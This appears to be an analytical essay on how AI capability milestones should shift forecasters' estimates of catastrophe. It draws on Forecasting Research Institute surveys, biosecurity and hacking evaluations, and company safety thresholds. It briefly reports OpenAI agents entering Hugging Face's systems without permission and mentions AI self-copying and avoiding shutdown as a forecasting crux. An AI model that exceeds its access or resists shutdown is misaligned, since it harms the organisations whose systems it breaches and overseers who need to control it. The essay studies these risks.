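The combinations had large effects. If all four events happened, the group's average would rise from 0.94% to about 10%, and if none happened it would fall to about 0.3%. Sceptics who are unmoved by each new test score can therefore still have a fairly clear idea of what would alarm them.

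Estimates of very small probabilities also depend a lot on how researchers ask for them. In a 2023 survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Experienced forecasters' answers presumably vary less, but the difference between 0.1% and 0.2% is still too small to support strong conclusions.

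### Eight weeks of argument

A milestone might narrow the gap between two people's estimates more than it changes either estimate. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The sceptical side had nine superforecasters and two experts, and the concerned side had eleven experts. They read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

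The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments weren't why they changed their estimates. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of a larger question. They wanted ones that would resolve by 2030. For a typical pair of participants, with estimates 22.7 percentage points apart, one of the best cruxes would be expected to narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points, or 5%. Progress in many AI abilities and the near-term economic effects of AI, which people often discuss, were weak cruxes.

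The answer to a question can change two people's estimates without bringing those estimates closer together. Suppose an alarming event would double a sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 0.2% and raise a concerned person's from 20% to 30%. The gap between them would grow from 19.9 to 29.8 percentage points.

Ability was a weak crux partly because the two sides expected much the same thing in the long run. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. A milestone on the way to something both sides expect can't do much to settle their disagreement. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic thought this would happen in 2450.

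Even the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery, while the concerned side gave 40%. Evidence about how quickly people hand over control to AI might therefore be more useful to this debate than further evidence about what AI can do.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics doubted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The concerned side would be relieved if several more years of progress produced no such finding. The attack on Hugging Face was roughly the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for, though breaking into a company's servers falls far short of escaping human control.

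Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following peers is sensible if they know more or have thought harder. But if everyone in a group is waiting for the others to move, a milestone could persuade each of them privately without changing their published estimates.

Conservation of expected evidence helps explain why the two sides remained so far apart. A consistent sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance of ever raising that estimate to 20%. Someone at 20% can give up to about an 80% chance of ending near zero, because she thinks it 80% likely that 2100 will arrive without a catastrophe. So if the two sides ever agree, both should expect it to be mostly because the concerned side has become less worried. But most of that reassurance could come only late in the century, when the danger had passed,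 and a single quiet year in the 2020s provides very little.

### Slow and rapid progress

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about broad scenarios for AI progress rather than single events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their answers about global catastrophes, defined as events that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

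The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. Both optimists and pessimists reasoned that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

A simplified calculation shows how a milestone could affect these estimates. Suppose slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities. A forecaster who accepts the median figures for 2100 should put the risk at:

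risk = 2% + 8% × P(rapid)

If she gives rapid progress a 25% chance, her risk estimate is 4%. Suppose an AI system then reaches a milestone that was three times as likely under rapid progress as under slower progress. Her odds on rapid progress go from 1:3 to 1:1, or 50%, and her risk estimate rises to 6%. A second, independent milestone of equal strength would take her to 75% and 8%, and a third to 90% and 9.2%. The third adds less because she was already fairly sure that progress was rapid. Evidence about pace alone can't raise her risk estimate above 10%, which is what it would be if she were certain that progress is rapid. To go higher, she would need other evidence, such as how AI systems behave when their instructions get in the way, or how governments respond when something goes wrong.

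The 10% limit comes from treating all rapid futures as equally dangerous. A forecaster who thinks progress far beyond the rapid scenario would be more dangerous could go above 10% after seeing evidence of such progress.

Experts may disagree more about what capable AI would do than about when it will arrive. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about three scenarios for 2030. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. The researchers found that the main source of disagreement was what a given level of ability would do to the economy, rather than how capable AI will become. The study covered growth, jobs and wealth, not catastrophe, but the sceptics and the concerned side in 2023 were divided in much the same way.

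### What the two-scenario sum leaves out

Medians don't strictly combine as they do in the calculation above. The expert with the median answer for slow progress may not be the one with the median answer for rapid progress. Three invented experts show how much this can matter:

| | P(rapid) | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| Expert B | 50% | 2% | 3% | 2.5% |
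| Expert C | 25% | 8% | 30% | 13.5% |
| Median | 25% | 2% | 10% | 2.5% |

The formula gives 4% for the first three medians, but the median of the experts' overall estimates is 2.5%. With other numbers, the formula could underestimate the overall median instead. It works for one person's own three probabilities but is only a rough guide for a group.

The figures are also conditional forecasts, so they don't estimate what would happen if somebody changed the pace of AI. For example, rapid progress might usually come with fierce competition between companies, which might cause part of the danger by making them careless. If so, a chip shortage that slowed AI without reducing competition would lower the risk by less than the gap between 10% and 2%.

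AI progress could be slow until 2030 and still speed up later in the century. Both sides in the 2023 project thought AI would very probably surpass people at most cognitive work by 2100. If the panel's experts expect this even after a slow start, much of the fivefold gap must come from a belief that powerful AI is safer when it arrives later. That belief fits McAleese's argument that extra years of preparation reduce the danger.

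The 25% for rapid progress was only an illustration, partly because the panel's best-known figures on this are hard to interpret. In an earlier survey, the average expert's answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which left nearly half for a moderate scenario. The institute first reported these figures as probabilities, but the question had asked what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched reality.

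The share of a panel expected to call progress rapid is different from the probability that progress will be rapid. One forecaster might be sure that AI in 2030 will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and expect that otherwise no one will. Both could answer 23% despite having very different views of the future. The institute corrected the wording of its report in December 2025 after readers pointed out the problem.

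Readers also objected that the slow scenario isn't very slow. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. The panel had no separate option for slower progress. One of the researchers replied that the question asked for the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached that scenario's level in 2025. The 2% figure therefore shouldn't be taken as the risk if AI stops improving.

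Real milestones can be hard to fit into these scenarios, as the Riemann proof shows. In the full description of slow progress, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run labs. A machine-checked proof in which Claude did much of the work fits that description badly. But the rapid scenario also includes robots that can help in any home or factory, and the proof provides almost no evidence about those. So a panel member should probably shift a good deal of probability from slow to moderate progress, and less to rapid. The two-scenario formula can't represent this because it has no moderate scenario.

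### Why a single test matters so little

The fivefold gap compares two estimates, each assuming the forecaster already knows which future she is in. The tiny scores for test results also account for how likely each answer is and how much uncertainty remains afterwards. Putting the gap and the scores on the same scale removes much of the apparent conflict between them.

For the forecaster who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and puts the risk of catastrophe at 4%, learning for certain whether progress will be slow or rapid would be worth 7.8% of the maximum, only a little more than the 6.34% for the superforecasters' top question. She would still have over 90% of her uncertainty about catastrophe.

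A single milestone provides only part of that knowledge. A milestone with a 60% chance of happening under rapid progress and a 20% chance under slow progress scores 1.2%. If the chances are 60% and 50%, which is probably closer to the truth for most tests, it scores 0.07%. The superforecasters put chess and football-playing robots in that range.

A scenario also covers far more than a test does. To know that progress had been rapid by 2030, the forecaster would need to know that AI could do research, software development, office work and physical work about as cheaply and reliably as people do today. A test result covers only a small part of one of these. Many such results together could be strong evidence of rapid progress, as long as they didn't all measure the same ability.

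This doesn't explain everything, because the superforecasters in the first project said that reaching human-machine parity by 2040, a very broad milestone, would barely change their estimates. The difference may be partly that the two projects asked about different outcomes. Reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people is much harder than killing a tenth of it, and someone could think that capable AI makes the smaller disaster more likely without thinking it could cause the larger one. Some sceptics in the 2023 project also argued that AI would need strong physical abilities, not just cognitive ones, to do severe harm, and the rapid scenario includes physical abilities.

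The projects also surveyed different people. The median figures of 2% and 10% come from AI experts, while the very low scores for ability come from superforecasters who already thought extinction very unlikely. The concerned experts in the first project thought parity would matter. So the fivefold gap doesn't show that the sceptics of 2023 now see ability as dangerous.

The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, meaning an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. The most common expectations were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

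Such an event shouldn't transform the estimates of people who expected it, even though it will probably be the biggest AI story of its year. A milestone can multiply a credence by at most 1 divided by the milestone's prior probability. If an expert who gave the event a 62% chance is consistent, it can raise her estimate of catastrophe by a factor of at most about 1.6. The limit is about 1.4 for a superforecaster who gave it 70%, and nearly 3 for a member of the public who gave it 35%. An event that came much earlier than expected, or in a more sinister way, could justify a bigger change, because its details would have been less likely beforehand. A milestone might also lower the risk by making people act, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's work pointed out.

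### Longer lives, much the same satisfaction

Between 16 June and 7 July 2026, the same panel also forecast benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy, now 79 years, to reach 85 by 2100 after slow AI progress and 95 after rapid progress. The median expert expected annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall from about 2.5 million in 2023 to 1.65 million in 2050 after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress. Annual economic growth in rich countries, which has averaged about 2% for two decades, would reach 5% in 2050 after rapid progress.

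A milestone that makes rapid progress more likely should therefore raise hopes as well as fears. When the forecaster in the earlier example raises her probability of rapid progress from 25% to 50%, the same simplified reasoning implies that her estimated risk of a global catastrophe rises from 4% to 6%, and her expected US life expectancy in 2100 rises from 87.5 years to 90.

Experts didn't expect people to be much more satisfied with their lives. When pollsters ask people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, the average is 5.44, and it has barely changed in over a decade. Most median forecasts for 2040 were between about 5.5 and 5.6 whatever the pace of AI progress, and none was above 6.1. Some forecasters thought the new wealth would go mostly to a few people, or that AI could leave many without a sense of purpose.

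The measure may partly explain this. The average stayed almost flat through the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, so it might not reflect a large improvement either. People may also judge their lives against what has become normal, so someone who lives to 95 and never loses a child to malaria could still answer 5.5. Whether that future counts as flourishing depends on whether flourishing means how well people's lives go or how satisfied they say they are.

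Rapid AI progress could also prevent flourishing without killing anyone. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. A country that became authoritarian could have long life expectancy and fast growth, and avoid global catastrophe, but still be a much worse place to live.

For this reason, lowering the risk of catastrophe may do little for the chance of flourishing. Suppose someone gives a 96% chance of avoiding a catastrophe and a 30% chance of flourishing if we do. Assuming a catastrophe rules out flourishing, her overall chance of flourishing is 28.8%. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise this only to 30%, while raising the chance of flourishing without a catastrophe from 30% to 40% would bring it to 38.4%. These numbers are invented, but whenever catastrophe is unlikely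 and flourishing is far from certain, most of the possible gain comes from improving the futures without a catastrophe.

Many of the experts doubted that treatments discovered by AI would be the main cause of fewer deaths from tuberculosis or malaria in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep people from getting existing treatments. This suggests that a forecaster would learn less about flourishing from AI designing a malaria drug than from how many villages had the drug some years later.

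## Can a test score be turned into a probability of harm?

Most test results barely change forecasters' estimates of catastrophe, partly because a chess rating or a puzzle score has so little to do with any particular disaster. Tests of skill in virology or hacking are more relevant, since people could use those skills to do great harm. Researchers have tried to estimate the probability of that harm from these scores. The hardest part is inferring what people can do with an AI's help from what the AI does in a test.

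### A virology test and the risk of an epidemic

The Virology Capabilities Test is a written exam on troubleshooting complex laboratory work with viruses. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on questions matched to each expert's field.

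The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters, made some months before o3's score was known. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but o3 had done it by April 2025.

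A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the milestone is reached should give the milestone at most a 20% chance, because 20% × 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. If the milestone is reached, she should raise her estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%, unless she has learned something reassuring in the meantime.

A later survey by the institute shows no sign of a fivefold rise in forecasters' estimates, though the comparison is loose because the respondents were different people. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned a new panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, months after o3 had reached the milestone. The panel's median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though it also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people.

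Perhaps the test mattered less than the 1.5% implied. The new panel may also have been counting on safeguards. In the original study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if companies kept their models closed and protected them against jailbreaks, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

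Even a real fivefold rise would hardly affect a forecaster's P(doom). If the annual risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, the ten-year risk would rise from about 3% to about 14%. But a global catastrophe would have to kill over 800 million people, thousands of times as many. If one in a thousand such epidemics (an invented figure) grew that large, the ten-year risk of global catastrophe by this route would rise from 0.003% to 0.014%.

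### What novices did with AI's help

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models, including the same o3, help beginners with the physical work. In the trial, 153 volunteers with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for parts of making a virus. Of the volunteers, 77 were randomly assigned access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

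The study's main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five in the internet-only group (6.6%). This difference is too small to suggest that AI made people worse. The result doesn't rule out a substantial benefit either, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet-only group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

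Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI may have helped people get further through the tasks without helping more of them finish within eight weeks.

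The written test only required o3 to answer questions that experts had written in precise technical language. A novice has to know what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong and then do the work by hand. Both groups in the trial found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over time, the group with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. On the one task where the researchers could check, people who used AI more did no better.

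Forecasters had expected much more. Before the results came out, the median member of Parry and colleagues' panel predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The median virologist predicted 30% and 40%, and the median superforecaster 8% and 16%, although there were few of either. This panel overestimated how useful AI would be in a laboratory, whereas the earlier panel had expected AI to take years longer than it did to match experts on a written test.

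The trial offers more reassurance against a large effect of AI than against a smaller one. Success was so rare that the researchers calculated they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of a novice's odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose a forecaster had thought it equally likely that AI triples the odds or makes no difference. With the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, a result with no significant difference was 27% likely if AI triples the odds and 95% likely if it makes no difference. Her probability that AI triples the odds should therefore fall from 50% to 22%. If she had been considering a doubling instead, it should fall only to 40%.

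The panel's reaction was also mild. When Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results and surveyed them again, 26 lowered their estimates of the probability of a large outbreak, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The trial used models from mid-2025 and was more than half over when GPT-5 came out. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people may have learned to use them better. The trial also didn't measure how much AI helps trained biologists, who are better at judging its suggestions. In other ways the novices' work was easier than a real attacker's would be, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into a complete project. The trial is a good reason to be wary of inferring practical ability from a written test, but a much weaker reason to think that the AI of late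 2026 is safe.

### How many people could do it, and how many would?

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* draws a much more alarming conclusion from the written test. It points out that only a few hundred virologists come from top programmes, and that they have had little wish to start a pandemic. It argues that if AI makes their skills available to hundreds of millions of people, the probability of a deliberate release grows "by orders of magnitude". That might follow if everyone with access to the AI acquired the skills, but most of the novices in the trial failed despite having access.

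*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the research behind such fears as nascent and often speculative. Since then, researchers have built models that at least make their assumptions explicit. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) models attacks by one person or a very small group. He starts with the number of people who have a relevant education, then estimates how many of them could make a virus without being detected and would want to try, and how likely an attack would be to cause an epidemic.

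Righetti supposes that AI enables ten more in every hundred science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. He estimates that, without further safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The median estimates from eleven reviewers were 0.1% and 0.6%.

These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and 0.15% to 13% with it, so the top of the range without the AI is above his central estimate with it. His estimate of the increase is probably more reliable than either figure alone. If he has overestimated how often an attack becomes an epidemic, for example, the error affects both figures and mostly cancels when we compare them.

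His assumption is about what people can do, so no written test could show that it has come true. He defines it as a result that a randomised trial would have to find. Hong and colleagues, including Righetti, found no such gain in 2025, although most of their participants hadn't graduated and the tasks were simpler.

Parry and colleagues asked their panel about a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. This fivefold difference would raise the panel's median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to only 0.7%. The small increase could be explained if novices accounted for 0.1 percentage points of the original risk, and things their skills don't affect, such as accidents in professional laboratories, accounted for the other 0.2. Multiplying only the novices' part by five gives 0.2% + 0.5% = 0.7%. The panel didn't expect such a result soon.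 Its median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

### A hacking test and the success of an attack

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to connect test scores to one step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, a criminal gang tricks its way into a large company's systems, installs malicious software and steals data or money. The expected damage per year is:

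number of gangs × attempts per gang × P(getting in) × P(malware works) × P(gang achieves its aims) × damage per attack

Each probability assumes the gang has completed the earlier steps. The study covers only the malware step. Professional forecasters had already put the gang's chance of success without AI at 25%.

To see how this chance depends on AI's ability, Murray and colleagues chose five puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking skill. The fastest human team took seven minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each puzzle, cybersecurity experts estimated the gang's chance of success if this were the hardest one its AI could solve. They worked in two groups, read each other's estimates, talked for five minutes and gave final answers. The table averages the final answers of the five experts whose estimates cover every puzzle.

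| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

If a new AI solves the hardest puzzle and everything else in the formula stays the same, Group A's 72% implies almost three times the expected damage of the 25% baseline, while Group B's 38% implies about one and a half times.

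Group A thought that many gangs have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that each puzzle isolates one problem, while a real attack involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use an AI effectively. The novice trial fits Group B's reasoning better, although biology and hacking are very different. An AI can type commands into a computer itself, but it needed the novices to do the physical work in the laboratory.

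The discussions may have widened the gap. One member of Group A raised their answer for the four-hour puzzle from 40% to 55% after seeing the others' answers of 55% and 60%. In Group B, where the answers were about 33%, the same person might have lowered it. With so few experts and only 15 minutes per puzzle, the percentages deserve little weight. The disagreement is more informative, because better scores on more puzzles wouldn't resolve it. Murray and colleagues recommend measuring the steps of an attack more directly, for example with trials of how much AI helps people carry them out.

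The experts also assumed that the gang could use the AI freely. Suppose safeguards prevent four gangs in five from doing so, and that gangs with the AI have a 58% chance of success, the average of the five final answers, while the others have 25%. The average gang's chance is then about 32%. An estimate of danger could therefore be far too high if it ignores safeguards that work, or far too low if it relies on safeguards that fail.

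*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends this approach to entire scenarios. Each scenario can contain tens of uncertain quantities, and experts must estimate each one at five levels of AI ability. That makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but the experts still have to decide, for every quantity, what they can infer about the real world from a test score.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

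AI companies have to decide how to handle a new model before anyone agrees on the probability that it will cause harm. They use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have promised to add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. They are meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too.

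A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company couldn't rule out this level for its unreleased Astra model. OpenAI restricted the model's network access, monitored its reasoning and paused internal work that didn't meet the new security requirements. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. When experts tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. Inferring harm from this evidence takes a much smaller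 step than inferring it from the virology exam, because breaking into well-defended software is already a large part of the harm.

OpenAI didn't say how likely Astra was to cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal group reviews separate reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and advises the company's leaders on whether to release the model. A threshold lets the company act while the probability is still unknown, as it did in August.

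Somebody must still decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, which is hard without at least a rough probability. For an attack that would cost $200 billion, a 1% chance means an expected loss of $2 billion and a 0.01% chance means $20 million, and those two losses would justify very different precautions.

Scores for safeguards are no easier to turn into probabilities than scores for ability. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, a person who tried 20 times would succeed at least once 83% of the time. The true figure could be much lower, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI's other defences might catch someone who kept trying, but we can't calculate it from the refusal rate alone.

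A model can add to the risk of harm even if it is below a developer's threshold. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2, but wrote that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

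Forecasters shouldn't count a company's announcement that a model has crossed a threshold as new evidence if they have already accounted for the test results behind it. The announcement might even be reassuring if it brings safeguards that the company would otherwise have added later or not at all.

Companies can also revise their thresholds. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing required. In December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies adopt shared limits and prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a limit.

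According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, they would base the limits on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, so it is even less closely related to any particular harm than a virology exam score. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI suggests that the first limit focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which is more clearly connected to danger.

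### Capability and power

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. They think people who infer catastrophe from AI's abilities often confuse capability with power. Capability is what an AI can do, while power is how much it can affect the world, which depends on what people let it control. An AI might run a simulated electricity grid perfectly but would have no power over the real grid until engineers connected it.

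Narayanan and Kapoor expect such connections to take a long time to form. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises their view: AI's meaningful effects will depend on long-term diffusion, its gradual spread through society, rather than on sudden breakthroughs. Businesses need new products, procedures and skills before they can make good use of a general-purpose AI. Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories. They think society should prepare by becoming more resilient rather than by restricting powerful AI to a few organisations.

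This is a strong objection to inferring rapid economic change from a test score. It also applies to scenarios in which AI is gradually given control of governments and companies, since millions of people would have to go along with that. But some harms don't require wide adoption. The attacker Righetti describes is one person or a very small group, and OpenAI's framework warns that Critical hacking ability could lead to "catastrophe from unilateral actors".

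Slow diffusion can even make such harms worse, because defences also take time to spread. Suppose an AI discovers a flaw in software that runs on a million computers, and the maker releases a fix. If owners install it on 95% of those computers within a month, attackers can still target the other 50,000.

An AI that is good at hacking may also gain power that nobody meant to give it. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. Capability is therefore harder to separate from power for hacking than for running an electricity grid.

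But attackers also face obstacles. A terrorist with an excellent AI still needs materials, practical skill and a way to avoid the police, and the novices in the trial struggled even with a laboratory and supplies. For any new ability, a forecaster can therefore ask how many people would have to change what they do before it caused serious harm. That number is probably many millions for a permanent handover of the economy to AI, but may be just one for an attack on a hospital's computers.

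## What happened to people's estimates when milestones were reached?

Predicting what AI will be able to do and predicting how much harm it will cause may be quite different skills. If so, someone who foresaw a milestone doesn't automatically deserve more trust about catastrophe. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, allows a partial test of this. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

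### Who saw the olympiad gold coming?

The forecasters badly underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious mathematics contest for school students. The table shows the probability each group had given to this result and to the scores AI achieved on three benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

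| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were wrong too, but by less. A reader who had trusted the two groups equally on the pace of AI progress should have raised her trust in the experts' view from 50% to 79% after the olympiad result, because the result was 3.7 times as likely on that view (8.6 ÷ 2.3). Multiplying the ratios for all four results would raise her trust above 98%, but the results are not independent enough to justify that.

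Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in green technology, but the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Perhaps the superforecasters expected less technological change in general, which made them more accurate than the experts on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change.

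The people with the best short-run record also had no distinctive view of the long run, since the correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. Suppose two forecasters put catastrophe at 20% and 0.1%. A reader who trusts them equally might take the average, 10%. If the first had given the olympiad gold an 8.6% chance and the second 2.3%, and she weighted all their forecasts by that result, her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 16%. The tournament gives her little reason to do this. She has reason to trust the first forecaster more about the next mathematical milestone, and perhaps about when powerful AI will arrive, but she has learned much less about whether it would cause a catastrophe.

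The lack of a correlation is fairly weak evidence, because only some of the 38 questions were about AI and many were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Such scores are also noisy, which could hide a real link between accuracy and good judgment about risk. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

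### The olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about how AI would develop, and they looked for a disagreement that events could settle soon. They found one in the same olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance that an AI would win gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025 at under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16%. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure, which would earn him more credit if he won, but ended up treating his forecast as exactly 16%. Yudkowsky won the bet, though he too had thought the event unlikely.

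The stake was "1 bit of epistemic credit", or a factor of two, because Yudkowsky had given the gold twice the probability that Christiano had. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained a factor of only about 1.1, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano at first suggested that someone who trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight if an AI won gold. A reader objected that this was far too much, since neither man had thought hard about olympiad problems, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, but people wanted to know whose whole picture of AI was right.

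He also wrote down beforehand how a gold medal would change his own estimates, which few forecasters do. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt increase in AI abilities, might rise from 30% to 50%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3. Since a gold would have raised the 25%, four olympiads without one should have lowered it slightly, to about 23.7%.

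Christiano thought a sudden advance in programs that prove theorems wouldn't show that progress is jumpy in crowded fields, because few people had invested in them. He also thought the result would be little evidence of how much money would flow into AI before it became transformative, because proving theorems wasn't very valuable. He and Yudkowsky had looked for bets on those questions and failed to find any.

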